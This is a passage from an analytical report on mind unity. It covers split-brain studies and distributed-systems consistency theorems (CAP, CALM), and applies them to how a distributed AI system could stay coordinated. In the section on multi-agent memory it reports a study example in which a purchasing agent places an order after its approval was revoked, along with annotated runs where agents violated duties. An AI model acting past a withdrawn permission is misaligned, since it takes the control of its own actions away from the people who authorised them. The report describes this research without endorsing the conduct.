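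Those times allow a rough check on Pinto's estimate. A choice between two equally likely numbers carries one bit. If all the extra time was spent on the transfer, the channel carried three to five bits per second, which is more than Pinto suggested but still tiny.

Pinto's team replied that cross-cueing should slow patients down, but their patients pointed just as quickly when the stimulus and the hand were on opposite sides. The critics answered that the patients had practiced for years, and that each hemisphere's control of the arm on its own side could also explain the result. They also noted that Pinto's team had not reported response times for the spoken answers. This gap seems more important, because arm control cannot help with speech, and a delay would be hard to explain without cueing or slow transfer.

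The two camps spoke at the same symposium in March 2026, and the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026) contains their abstracts. Miller reported that some patients from a new German group had done a computerised version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, since a glance towards the stimulus would show it to both hemispheres. He found no sign of a unified control system. De Haan, who had worked with Pinto, maintained that a split brain does not necessarily contain two conscious agents.

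Both studies could be right about their own patients. The German patients had surgery within the last few years, whereas Pinto's had it decades before he tested them. According to Discover, Pinto's team raised the possibility that the hemispheres had developed new ways to reconnect over that time.

### One subject, two, or no whole number

The philosophers in this debate mostly accept the same laboratory results but disagree about how to count the minds in a split-brain patient. Tim Bayne's "subject unity" requires only that all the experiences in a system belong to one subject. On this view, a split-brain patient could be a single subject whose experiences fit together badly, like someone watching a film with the sound out of sync. Thomas Nagel thought that no whole number of minds fitted these patients, and de Haan and colleagues suggest this might mean, for example, one and a half first-person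 perspectives. They credit Elizabeth Schechter, among others, with the further possibility that a patient contains a whole number of agents who share some experiences and decisions but not others.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) describes each hemisphere after surgery as a source of its own perceptual information, memories, intentions and aptitudes, though the two still interact. The hemispheres have lost much of what this report's first section calls shared state. But they keep a common past and presumably most of their goals, and they seem to settle on one course of action nearly all the time. A patient can therefore be a fairly well-unified agent even if Nagel's question has no answer.

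### A centimetre of fibres

Almost nothing crosses between the hemispheres after a complete cut, but a little more does in a German patient known as BT. His surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre at the very back, in a section called the splenium. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, puts the part removed at roughly 90%.

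*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared BT with three patients whose cuts were complete. In five bedside tasks, patients counted fingers held up to one side, located touches on their fingers, named objects by feel, copied patterns with coloured blocks and made hand gestures on command. Each task had trials that one hemisphere could handle alone and trials that, on the usual account, needed information from the other. A patient counted as disconnected on a task if they beat chance on the first kind of trial but not on the second. Because the splenium mainly links visual areas, the researchers expected BT to pass the visual task and fail the rest.

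He passed them all. The table gives the number of correct answers on the three tasks for which the researchers could define a chance level.

| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers, one hemisphere | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | no data |
| Counting fingers, across | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | no data |
| Locating touch, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
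| Locating touch, other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming objects, right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming objects, left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

Bekir and colleagues also defined a disconnection score, the share of correct answers within one hemisphere minus the share across the two. For touch, the score is 0 for BT, 0.5 for NR, 0.75 for LJ and 0.87 for TJ. TJ's object-naming test ended after one trial with her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing in it, though the same hand could point out exactly where the experimenter had touched it.

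The numbers are small, and the touch results are much more convincing than those from the naming and block-pattern tasks. In the naming task, BT's four out of five counts as a success and NR's three out of five counts as chance, though the scores differ by only one item. NR also copied the block patterns perfectly with both hands, possibly because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

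Brain scans support the same conclusion. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) studied four patients with complete cuts and two with partial cuts: BT and a patient who kept about 62% of the corpus callosum. They scanned the patients at rest using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Regions whose activity rises and falls together count as functionally connected. In the patients with complete cuts, connectivity between the hemispheres had largely collapsed. In both patients with partial cuts, it looked much like that of 100 healthy adults. Miller told Fernandez that some of BT's networks seemed to take an unusual route from the front of the brain to the back, where they may cross on the remaining fibres.

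### What one patient can show

BT's single case is enough to disprove the claim that every adult brain needs most of its corpus callosum to pass these tests. It doesn't show that a centimetre is enough for most people, or explain how BT's brain came to manage with so little.

BT's first tests came 70 months after surgery, so he may have had symptoms that faded as his brain reorganised, or he may never have had any. Earlier patients with only the splenium remaining give mixed results. One patient tested within six months of surgery had some disconnections. So did another, who was probably tested within a year and may have had a smaller remnant than BT. These cases don't separate the effect of time since surgery from the effect of the remnant's size. Miller suspects that most of the reorganisation happens in the first year, and his team has begun to follow patients over time.

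BT also had longer to recover than the people in the comparison group, who were tested 6, 26 and 34 months after surgery. Time alone probably does not explain the difference, though, because Pinto's patients still could not compare pictures across the midline after decades. The deep connections do not explain it either, because all four German patients had them. The remaining fibres seem to matter, but the tasks may have missed functions that depend on the front of the corpus callosum, and the researchers do not know whether the fibres carry raw sensation or something more abstract.

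The number of fibres seems even less decisive in people born without a corpus callosum. *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* reports that, in scans of eight such adults, activity in the two hemispheres was as well coordinated as in matched controls. A brain that develops without a corpus callosum can apparently organise itself to use other routes, but an adult brain that loses the whole structure at once mostly cannot.

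The partial cuts also bear on integrated information theory, which makes an unusually definite prediction. It holds that a system's consciousness depends on Φ (phi), a measure of how strongly its parts act on one another as a whole, and that minds exist where Φ is at a maximum. According to the theory, the two hemispheres form one mind as long as Φ is higher for both together than for either alone. Φ for the whole falls as the surgeon cuts, and one mind becomes two when the loss of a few more axons takes it below the value for a single hemisphere. Christof Koch argued at the 2026 symposium that the German patients support this.

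These findings are consistent with a sudden split, but they hardly test it. The patients in the scanning study had about 0%, 10% or 62% of the corpus callosum left, and only those with none showed disconnection. A sudden split anywhere below 10% would produce this pattern, but so would a steep, gradual decline. The studies also measured behaviour and synchrony, not Φ. Under recurrent processing theory, a rival account, a mind can stay whole even after a complete cut, so the answer to how many minds are in TJ's head still depends on which theory one assumes.

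### Joining two brains

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are conjoined twins whose skulls are fused. The Week's *A bond like no other* describes a thin line in their brain images that appears to connect one girl's thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to the other's. In one scene, Krista took a drink while Tatiana was looking elsewhere. Tatiana's eyes went wide, and she put a hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa". Big Think's *Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* reports that their doctors thought it entirely possible that sensory signals could cross from one girl to the other.

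Scenes like this suggest that the twins share experiences, but twins joined at the head can also feel each other move. *A case of shared consciousness* concedes that practical experiments cannot directly show whether they share experiences. It argues that they most likely do, because of where in the brain the processing takes place, and that they could still be two distinct subjects.

A thin link joins BT's hemispheres, and another joins the twins' brains, yet BT behaves as one agent and the twins are two people. This may be because BT's hemispheres were fully connected for 22 years before the surgery, while each twin's brain developed mainly around its own internal connections. If so, a thin link might be enough to hold an existing mind together but not to make one mind out of two. This is speculative, particularly because the two links join different parts of the brain.

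Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, considered how someone might deliberately join two minds into one, which they describe as a split-brain operation in reverse. They guess, by analogy with the corpus callosum, that this would take at least millions of connections, while the implant they cite as an example had 96 electrodes.

Their account of how the brain settles on one focus of attention may help to explain BT. At any moment, an area of the cortex may have several possible interpretations of its input. Signals from other areas favour one of them, and once it wins, the area sends supporting signals to its neighbours. Different areas therefore tend to settle on the same object. For two brains to form one mind, each must be able to influence which interpretation wins in the other. That may take far less bandwidth than sharing everything each brain knows. If both brains already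 hold the same thousand candidates, ten bits are enough to pick one.

Each side would first have to learn what the other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days and more likely months or years, which fits the suspicion that BT's brain needed time to adapt. They suggest that a standard interface, once learned, would let strangers connect immediately. Artificial copies of one model would have an advantage because they would start with the same internal code.

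They also describe a partly joined mind, with several streams of attention that write to one shared memory. It would fall between the two designs for a superintelligence and need some way to merge what each stream had learned. Linking minds would not necessarily settle differences in goals. In one of their examples, two minds join to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist.

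### From brains to machines

If BT's case is typical, unity is not proportional to bandwidth. A system may stay largely unified after losing nine tenths of a link, but lose much of its unity if the last tenth goes too. This is an extrapolation from a handful of brains, and a computer, unlike a brain, can wait for data to cross a slow link. If engineers cut the bandwidth between a language model's chips by nine tenths, the model can still produce the same answer, up to ten times more slowly. Neurons keep firing whether or not a signal has arrived, so a brain has to manage with less information or find another route.

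The corpus callosum probably carries less data than the data-centre link in the previous section, which carries 12.5 gigabytes per second. Many neurons can fire several hundred times a second in short bursts, but those in the cortex seldom sustain more than about 100. If each hundredth of a second on an axon carries one bit, depending on whether the neuron fires, the whole corpus callosum could carry about 25 billion bits per second, or 3 gigabytes, and BT's remaining tenth about 0.3 gigabytes. Bursts and finer timing could add to these figures, but most neurons fire far less than 100 times a second most of the time, so the real traffic is probably much lower.

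If a machine needed no more bandwidth than a brain, an ordinary link between data centres would be enough to unify it. But it might need more, because the amount of data that has to cross the link depends on how the work is divided. Language models split across chips exchange intermediate results at every layer, while the brain has had a long time to evolve and learn a division of work that needs fewer long-distance signals. Designers might have to train a system with its low-bandwidth links already in place to get a similar division.

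Split-brain patients also have help that distant computers would lack, because their hemispheres share one body, see the same scene and hear the same voice. In *Splitting the brain*, Santander, Simonson and colleagues (2024) studied three patients with complete cuts and found some coupling between the hemispheres' visual areas when the patients rested with their eyes open, but not with their eyes closed. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) showed films to eight patients, six of them with complete cuts. Synchrony between the hemispheres rose, including in areas well beyond those that handle sensation and movement. Much of this synchrony may arise because the film drives both hemispheres at once, which requires no message between them.

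Hemispherotomy, a more drastic operation, shows how much these shared inputs may matter. Surgeons cut a damaged hemisphere off from the rest of the brain and from nearly all input and output, but leave it in place. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* reports sleep-like activity in such hemispheres while the patients are awake. The damage that led to the surgery complicates the comparison, but after a callosotomy each hemisphere keeps its senses and muscles, as *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* points out, so it can keep track of what the other is doing. Two halves of an AI system on different continents would have different surroundings, and each could act without the other noticing. They would probably need a better link than a split-brain patient's hemispheres do to stay equally coordinated.

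Whether such a system would have one stream of consciousness or several is a separate question. A split-brain patient may have two streams and still live as one person, and the Hogan twins are two people even though they may share some experiences. To predict what a superintelligence would do, it is more useful to know whether its parts can make different decisions.

De Haan and colleagues propose a way to test this in patients. The experimenter would ask the patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres often chose differently, that would count strongly against a single mind. The test would be much harder to interpret for copies of an AI model. Two copies with the same weights, prompt and random numbers would normally make the same choice without any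 link between them, and they might stop agreeing as soon as they had seen different things.

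## What a system with delayed or broken links cannot guarantee

Computer scientists have studied for decades how copies of the same data, stored in different places, can come to disagree. They have proved limits on how well the copies can agree when messages arrive late or not at all. These proofs are about stored data, so applying them to a mind is an extrapolation, and it works better for some of a mind's contents than for others.

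### The CAP theorem

In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Two years later, Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved him right. Their proof concerns a register, a very simple shared memory that holds one value, which clients can read or replace through any server. They define the three properties as follows:

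- Consistency means that all reads and writes fit into a single order in which "each operation looks as if it were completed at a single instant". The servers must behave like one machine that handles requests one at a time. A read that starts after a write has finished must return the new value or a later one.
- Availability means that every request to a working server eventually gets a response. There is no time limit.
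- Partition tolerance means that the other two guarantees hold even though the network may lose any number of messages.

The proof needs only two servers, A and B. The register starts at 0, and the link between the servers loses every message. A client asks A to write 1. Availability requires A to respond, so the write finishes. A client then asks B for the value, and B must respond too. B has received nothing from A, so it gives the same answer as if nobody had written anything, which is 0. This breaks consistency because the write of 1 had already finished.

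However intelligent server B is, it might guess correctly but cannot guarantee a correct answer, because its inputs are the same whether A's client wrote 1, wrote something else or wrote nothing.

Consistency can fail even when every message gets through. If the network has no clocks and no limit on delay, a server cannot tell a lost message from a late one. Since it has to respond eventually, it will sometimes respond before a slow message arrives. If servers have timers and every message arrives either within a known time or never, a server can send a query, wait for the longest possible round trip and treat silence as a fault. Its answers are then out of date only when messages have been lost. Gilbert and Lynch describe a protocol of this kind that also limits how long old values can survive once the link is working again.

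### What is wrong with "pick two"

Under the theorem, a system must choose between consistency and availability only during a partition. While the links work, it can have both. People often summarise the theorem as "consistency, availability, partition tolerance: pick two", but the Paper Trail's *The CAP FAQ* objects that nobody can pick partition tolerance, because a network either might break or won't.

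A system can favor consistency for some tasks and availability for others. In *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, Gilbert and Lynch describe services that designers split into parts with different trade-offs. The whole service then guarantees neither consistency nor availability, but it can still answer most requests promptly and enforce consistency where it matters.

Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, found a deeper problem with the definition of availability. If every partition eventually ends, a server can wait for the link to recover, give the right answer a week late and still count as available. The proof therefore strictly works only if a partition can last forever. Kleppmann prefers to measure availability as the share of requests answered within a time limit, such as half a second. A broken link then counts as a very long delay, and the important property of a system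 is how its response time depends on that delay.

A version of the CAP theorem that accounts for delay suits a mind spread over long distances much better. If the link between Earth and Mars worked perfectly, CAP would not force any choice, but a site on Mars that had to act within a minute still could not consult Earth. *Circumventing the CAP Theorem with Open Æthernet* (Borrill, 2026) describes a generalisation, the CAL theorem, which relates three quantities measured in time: how out of date the data may be, how long a response may take and how long messages appear to take. CAP is the extreme case in which the apparent message delay has no limit. Borrill proposes a redesigned data-centre network that would repair most faults before software detected them. That would make partitions rarer, but he accepts that cables can still be cut, and no network design shortens the time light takes to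 reach Mars.

### Limits that hold when every link works

Kleppmann credits Daniel Abadi, a database researcher, with a rule called PACELC that also covers normal operation. If there is a partition (P), a system must trade availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it must trade latency (L) against consistency (C). The second trade-off arises because the system keeps copies at several sites, so a site must either answer from its own copy, which may be out of date, or wait to check with the others.

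A simple inequality puts a number on this. Sandberg and Lipton (1988), in *PRAM*, described a shared memory that is faster and cheaper than others because it can reach an inconsistent state. (This is the computer scientist Jonathan Sandberg, not Anders Sandberg of the Jupiter brains.) Attiya and Welch, in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, credit them with the following bound and give it a precise proof. If *r* is the longest time a read can take, *w* the longest time a write can take and *d* the delay of a message, then

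*r* + *w* ≥ *d*.

The bound applies even to sequential consistency, a weaker guarantee than Gilbert and Lynch's. Sequential consistency requires all operations to fit into one order that preserves the sequence of each site's own operations, but this order need not match real time across sites.

To see why the bound holds, take two registers, X and Y, both starting at 0. One site writes 1 to X and then reads Y. At the same moment, the other site writes 1 to Y and then reads X. If each site finishes both steps in less than *d*, neither has received the other's write, so both read 0. But in any single order, one of the two reads comes after both writes and should have returned 1. The contradiction arises even if the clocks agree perfectly and every message takes the same time.

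Designers can choose which operation is slow. Attiya and Welch give one method in which reads are instant and writes take *d*, and another in which the reverse is true. Mavronicolas and Roth later covered every split in between.

Kleppmann summarises the fastest possible response times for three levels of consistency:

| Guarantee | What it promises | Must writes wait for the network? | Must reads wait? |
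|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability (Gilbert and Lynch's consistency) | One order that matches real time | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential consistency | One order that keeps each site's own sequence | Yes | No, or the reverse |
| Causal consistency | Nobody sees an effect before its cause | No | No |

The top row assumes that delays are unpredictable and clocks unsynchronised, as on the internet. The delay between planets is long but easy to predict. With exact clocks and a known delay *d*, Attiya and Welch show that linearizability is no slower than sequential consistency. Either reads or writes can be instant, but the other must still take *d*.

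Causal consistency is the strongest guarantee that never requires waiting, provided the copies also eventually converge. A site that shows an answer will also show the question, but two sites may show unrelated events in different orders. *Light Cone Consistency* (2026) cites a proof that, for some kinds of data, causally consistent stores need messages of unlimited size. It also proves that sites can reconcile conflicting versions only if they have kept the history that led to them.

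### A plan as a shared register

These results apply to a mind if something in it behaves like a register. The best candidate is the current plan, or a commitment such as "we are defending the northern site". Parts of the system read the plan to check what they should be doing, and write to it to change the plan for everyone.

Under this bound, the time to change the plan plus the time to consult it can't be less than the message delay. If every part is to act on the plan without pausing, a change can't take effect until all of them have had time to receive it. For example, an order that takes effect at noon must be sent early enough to reach everyone by then. If changes are to take effect immediately, every part must pause before acting in case a new plan is on its way.

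The single-process design avoids disagreement by waiting in every cycle, so a broken link stops it. The many-copies design keeps running, but its copies may be acting on different plans. A designer could also require waiting for only a few commitments and let everything else proceed without it.

### One reserve, two planets

Suppose a system has one site on Earth and one on Mars, and they share a reserve of credit that is only enough for one contract. Either site can spend it by signing a contract with local suppliers. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between the planets, depending on their orbital positions. Say it currently takes 10. At 12:00 an emergency strikes Mars, and the site there has until 12:05 to sign.

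As in the proof above, Mars could post a message that it is spending the reserve, check for a similar message from Earth, and sign if it finds none. If Earth does the same at 12:00, both sites find nothing and sign. Attiya and Welch prove a closely related result for shared queues. Adding an item can be instant, but removing one takes at least *d* in the worst case, because two sites could otherwise remove the same item. Similarly, either site could pay into the reserve at any time without asking the other.

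If Mars had until 12:20, it could ask Earth and wait for the reply. Ten minutes would also be enough if the clocks agreed and no message could be lost. Mars would announce its claim at 12:00 and wait until 12:10, by which time any claim that Earth had made at or before 12:00 would have arrived. The earlier claim would win, and the sites would agree in advance on who wins a tie. If the link might be down, though, Mars can't conclude from silence at 12:10 that Earth made no claim. If Mars has to decide by 12:05, the two sites can't safely have equal rights to the reserve.

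We can compare the remaining choices using invented numbers. Suppose the system loses 80 for each emergency it misses, and 500 if both sites sign, because it can't honour both contracts. Suppose also that out of every 100 occasions when at least one site has an emergency, 49 affect only Earth, 49 affect only Mars and 2 affect both at once.

| Rule | Emergencies missed | Double spends | Total cost | Total cost if a double spend costs 5,000 |
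|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sites wait | 102 | 0 | 8,160 | 8,160 |
| Both sites act | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Only Mars may spend without asking | 51 | 0 | 4,080 | 4,080 |

Acting without waiting does the least harm when conflicts are rare and the damage is modest, but it is the worst rule when a double spend is disastrous. Giving the reserve to one site is never worse than making both wait, because the owner can act and no conflict is possible. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the worst case over all sites, because Earth still has to ask the owner.

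The result also depends on how often the emergencies coincide. If a double spend counts as a loss of 500, letting both sites act is no longer the rule with the lowest loss once emergencies affect both sites on about 9 in 100 occasions. An enemy who knew the rule could make emergencies coincide by attacking both planets at once.

### Which contents need agreement

Most of what a mind stores is less troublesome than a last reserve. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains a theorem that separates the problems that need coordination from those that don't. Coordination here means extra messages, beyond the data the calculation needs, to establish that no part of the system has more to send. By the CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. A program *P* is monotonic if more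 input never takes away any output: whenever the set of inputs *S* is contained in *T*, *P*(*S*) is contained in *P*(*T*).

Consistency has a looser meaning here than in CAP. Sites may be temporarily out of date, but they must all reach the same final result regardless of the order in which messages arrive.

Hellerstein and Alvaro compare two tasks that look almost identical. In the first, several machines search for deadlocks, in which jobs wait for one another in a circle. Each machine knows about some of the waits and tells the others. Any machine that sees a complete circle can announce it at once, because learning about more waits can't undo it. In the second task, the machines look for stored objects to delete because nothing refers to them any more. A machine that finds no reference to an object can't safely delete it until it has heard from all the others, because any of them may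 hold one.

A site can safely report that at least one reactor has leaked, but it cannot report that none has until it has information on every reactor. Each site can add to its own log of observations separately, but conclusions drawn from that log may change when the logs are merged.

Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, let programmers use this idea. A CRDT is a data structure whose state only grows, in a sense its designer defines, and any two copies of it can be merged automatically. The simplest is a set that accepts only additions, which sites merge by pooling their items. Sites can also handle deletions this way by keeping a second growing set of deleted items. Amazon's shopping cart used this method, so customers could add and remove items without coordination between servers. Checkout still needed coordination, because an update that arrived afterward would be lost. The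 later fix was to send a list of the updates the server must process before checkout.

Avoiding coordination can save a lot of time. Hellerstein and Alvaro cite measurements in which fast data stores spent up to 90% of their time waiting to coordinate, and a store designed to avoid coordination ran more than a hundred times faster.

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that may choose among several permitted results, and derives CAP from it. In this account, coordination is needed for commitments, which are irrevocable decisions that rule out some possibilities without leaving open any that include them. For example, in an election with three voters, a server that has received two ballots for the same candidate can announce the winner without the third. If the first two ballots are split, it can safely report "no winner yet", but it can't declare a final result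 of "no winner" unless someone closes the polls. Closing them is a commitment because it rules out results that the last ballot could still have produced.

The table applies the same distinction to a mind with several sites.

| Content | Can each site update it alone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Log of observations | Yes | Pooling the logs loses nothing |
| Total amount of work done | Yes, if each site keeps its own count | The sites can add up the counts later |
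| Proposals for a new plan or goal | Yes | Proposals can pile up without conflict |
| Spending the last reserve | No | Another site may be spending it |
| Deleting a memory everywhere | No | Another site may still rely on it |
| Adopting a new goal | No | Another site may be adopting a different one |

Changes of goal need particular care because an automatic merge can hide the problem. The sites could always adopt the latest goal, and they would agree again after the next exchange of messages, but they might have spent hours working against each other in the meantime. This rule would also discard one site's change, even if that site had the better reason.

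Hellerstein's later paper also shows that if one component makes all the commitments the system needs, the components downstream need no coordination of their own. In many databases, for example, a shared log fixes the order of updates and every copy applies them in that order. A distributed mind could likewise send its exclusive decisions through one slow channel while its sites observe, calculate and propose at full speed.

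### Memory shared by AI agents

Teams of AI agents already run into these problems, usually without long distances between them. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, March 2026) compares agents that use one shared store with agents that keep their own memories and exchange selected items. Agents with a shared store can overwrite one another or read old information, while separate memories diverge. The paper argues that nobody had yet formally defined consistency for such memories. A definition would have to cover when one agent's update becomes visible to the others and what an agent should do when it finds conflicting records. Ordinary computer memory has precise rules for the order of updates, but agents store plans, evidence and summaries, which can contradict each other even when they have no words in common.

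By October, Yu, Wang and colleagues had defined something close to this, called execution consistency, in *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026). In their main example, a purchasing agent receives notice that its approval for an order has been revoked, but places the order anyway. The shared record is correct, but the agent hasn't acted on it. The definition is therefore based on what each agent was required to do and whether there is enough evidence to tell if it did so.

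The team built pairs of runs in which the agent met its duty in one run but not in the other. They then removed one piece of evidence, such as proof that the agent had received a message. In 328 of 398 pairs, this made the records of the two runs identical, so they no longer showed which agent had complied. Restoring the evidence made the records differ again in 321 of those 328 pairs. Annotators also checked 360 runs that the team had not constructed, and found violations in 43 and could not decide about 29. In 29 of the 43 runs with violations, an agent had relied on an unsupported assumption. These counts don't give a general failure rate, because one of the three sources of runs contained only failed tasks.

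Both papers describe trouble with changes that replace or withdraw something, the kind expected to need coordination under the CALM theorem. It is easier to build an agent that keeps adding to its notes than to make sure that every agent stops using a permission once someone has withdrawn it. Research has concentrated on the easier problem. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, undoing it or giving it up.

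### How far the theorems apply to a mind

The proofs assume that the value in the register could be anything and that the sites need exactly the same one. A mind can often function without exact agreement on arbitrary values.

If the two sites run the same model, their values are not arbitrary, so Mars may be able to predict what Earth would decide, although not what Earth has just seen. The sites can also settle many decisions beforehand. The rule "switch to plan B on 1 March" needs no further messages, but "if either site comes under attack, both switch to plan B" doesn't help a site that hasn't heard about the attack.

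Dividing authority works for a wider range of cases, as the reserve example showed. *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness* (2012) proves that some non-monotonic tasks need no coordination if each site has enough information to conclude that certain facts don't exist. When Mars owns the reserve, it can conclude from the ownership rule alone that Earth has not spent it. If the reserve is divisible, each site could own half, which would be enough for small emergencies but not for one that needed all of it.

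Many decisions also tolerate some disagreement. Two sites with slightly different estimates of next year's energy demand may still build compatible power stations. In a theoretical version of this problem, servers may settle on up to *k* different values. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* reports that, in a network with no time limits where servers may crash but messages are not lost, this is possible if and only if at most *k* − 1 servers crash. Accepting two different answers instead of one therefore lets the servers survive one crash instead of none. Hellerstein and Alvaro mention a practical example from training called Hogwild!, in which processors update a shared model without waiting for one another. This method provably still reaches a good solution under certain conditions.

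Finally, a system can act first and repair the damage later. An online shop may sell its last item twice, then send one customer an apology and a coupon. Repairing such mistakes is often cheaper than coordinating every sale, but repair doesn't work for a launched weapon, a deleted archive, or a new goal that a site has already acted on.

All of these methods either allow some disagreement or require the sites to coordinate in advance, while messages can still get through. Advance arrangements fail when something happens that nobody planned for. If Mars owns the reserve and then goes silent, Earth can't tell whether the site has been destroyed or only the link has failed. If Earth took the reserve back, it would be making a new commitment without knowing whether Mars was about to spend the money. A time limit partly solves this. If Mars's ownership expires at the end of each month unless Earth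 renews it, both sites can read the date from their own clocks, and Earth can safely take over on the first of the next month. Until then, Earth can't use the reserve, even if Mars can't either.

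## Coordination among copies that share a goal but see different things

Copies with identical goals can still do worse than a single mind, because each has to act without knowing what the others have seen. The consistency theorems limit what such copies can guarantee. A designer would also want to know how much worse the copies do on average because of the missing information, and how much of that loss a good rule can avoid.

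In economic team theory, a team is a group of decision-makers who have the same interests and starting beliefs but control different actions and act on different information. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory in the 1950s, in papers such as *Team Decision Problems* (Radner and Marschak, 1955), and later wrote a book about it, *Economic theory of teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972). Real firms fit the definition only roughly, since employees also have interests of their own. Copies of one model with one goal would fit it almost perfectly, at least until they diverged.

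### Two factories

Suppose two copies run factories that make parts for the same machine. Copy 1 chooses a setting *a*₁ and copy 2 chooses *a*₂. Each factory has an ideal setting, θ₁ or θ₂, that depends on local conditions, but the parts fit together better when the two settings match. Both copies want to minimise the same loss:

(*a*₁ − θ₁)² + (*a*₂ − θ₂)² + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

The number *k* measures how much a mismatch matters. The two ideals are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and each copy sees only its own.

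The copies could ignore what they see and follow a fixed plan. The best such plan is *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 0. The settings then always match, and each of the first two terms has an expected value of 1, so the expected loss is 2 for any *k*. Alternatively, each copy could choose its own ideal setting. The first two terms are then zero, but the settings can differ, so the expected loss is *k* times the expected value of (θ₁ − θ₂)², or 2*k*. At *k* = 1, this is the same loss as under the fixed plan.

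The best rule lies in between. Copy 1 knows θ₁ but has to average over everything copy 2 might do. Setting the derivative of its expected loss to zero gives

(*a*₁ − θ₁) + *k*(*a*₁ − E[*a*₂]) = 0,

where E[*a*₂] is the average of copy 2's setting. Copy 2 has a matching condition, and the two can hold together only if both settings average zero. Copy 1 should therefore choose *a*₁ = θ₁/(1 + *k*), and copy 2 should do the same with θ₂. At *k* = 1, each copy goes halfway to its ideal. The two local terms cost 1/4 each and the mismatch costs 1/2, which makes 1 in total.

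If the copies share everything, each knows both ideals, and the conditions become

(*a*₁ − θ₁) + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) = 0 and (*a*₂ − θ₂) + *k*(*a*₂ − *a*₁) = 0.

At *k* = 1, the solution is *a*₁ = (2θ₁ + θ₂)/3 and *a*₂ = (θ₁ + 2θ₂)/3. Each setting misses its ideal by a third of the difference between θ₁ and θ₂, and the two settings differ from each other by the same amount. The loss is 3 × (θ₁ − θ₂)²/9, with an expected value of 2/3.

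For any *k*, the expected loss is 2*k*/(1 + *k*) if each copy makes the best use of its own observation, and 2*k*/(1 + 2*k*) if they share everything.

| *k* | Fixed plan | Own observation only | Everything shared | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.167 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.818 | 0.952 | 0.866 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.980 | 0.995 | 0.985 |

Messages add almost nothing when a mismatch hardly matters. When it matters a great deal, copies that can't communicate might as well stick to the fixed plan, because local observations are almost useless unless the copies can share them. If copy 1 tells copy 2 what it saw and hears nothing back, the expected loss at *k* = 1 is 5/6, so one-way messages bring half the gain of two-way messages with half the traffic.

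The derivation found rules that neither copy could improve on its own, and a theorem of Radner's shows that they are also the best possible pair. As *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) states it, the theorem requires a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) loss and some technical conditions. Without convexity, a team can get stuck with inferior rules that neither copy can improve alone. Suppose two copies have to meet, and a meeting in the north is worth ten times as much as one in the south. If each expects the other to go south, neither gains by going north alone, even though they share a goal.

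### Planning many steps ahead

The factories act once, and a little calculus gives the best rule. Copies that act many times and learn something new at each step face a much harder problem. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved how much harder. (The paper first appeared in 2000.)

If a single agent sees the whole state of its world, a computer can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the problem. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known exact methods take exponential time. If two or more agents each see a different part, the problem is NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time method can solve it, and any exact method most likely takes doubly exponential time in the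 worst case.

The extra difficulty comes from the number of observation histories an agent might have. With two possible observations at each step, there are about a thousand histories of 10 steps and a billion of 30. A single agent can deal with one history at a time, working out how likely each state of the world is given what it has seen and then choosing the best action. A member of a team can't do this, because its best action depends on what its partner would do after each history the partner might have had. The partner's best actions depend on the first agent's in the same way, so a planner has to choose the actions for all histories together.

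The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a huge grid. Each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position and must name a tile for it, without knowing the other's position. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be identical, and if they are adjacent, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure of success only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid, and finding one can take an enormous amount of work.

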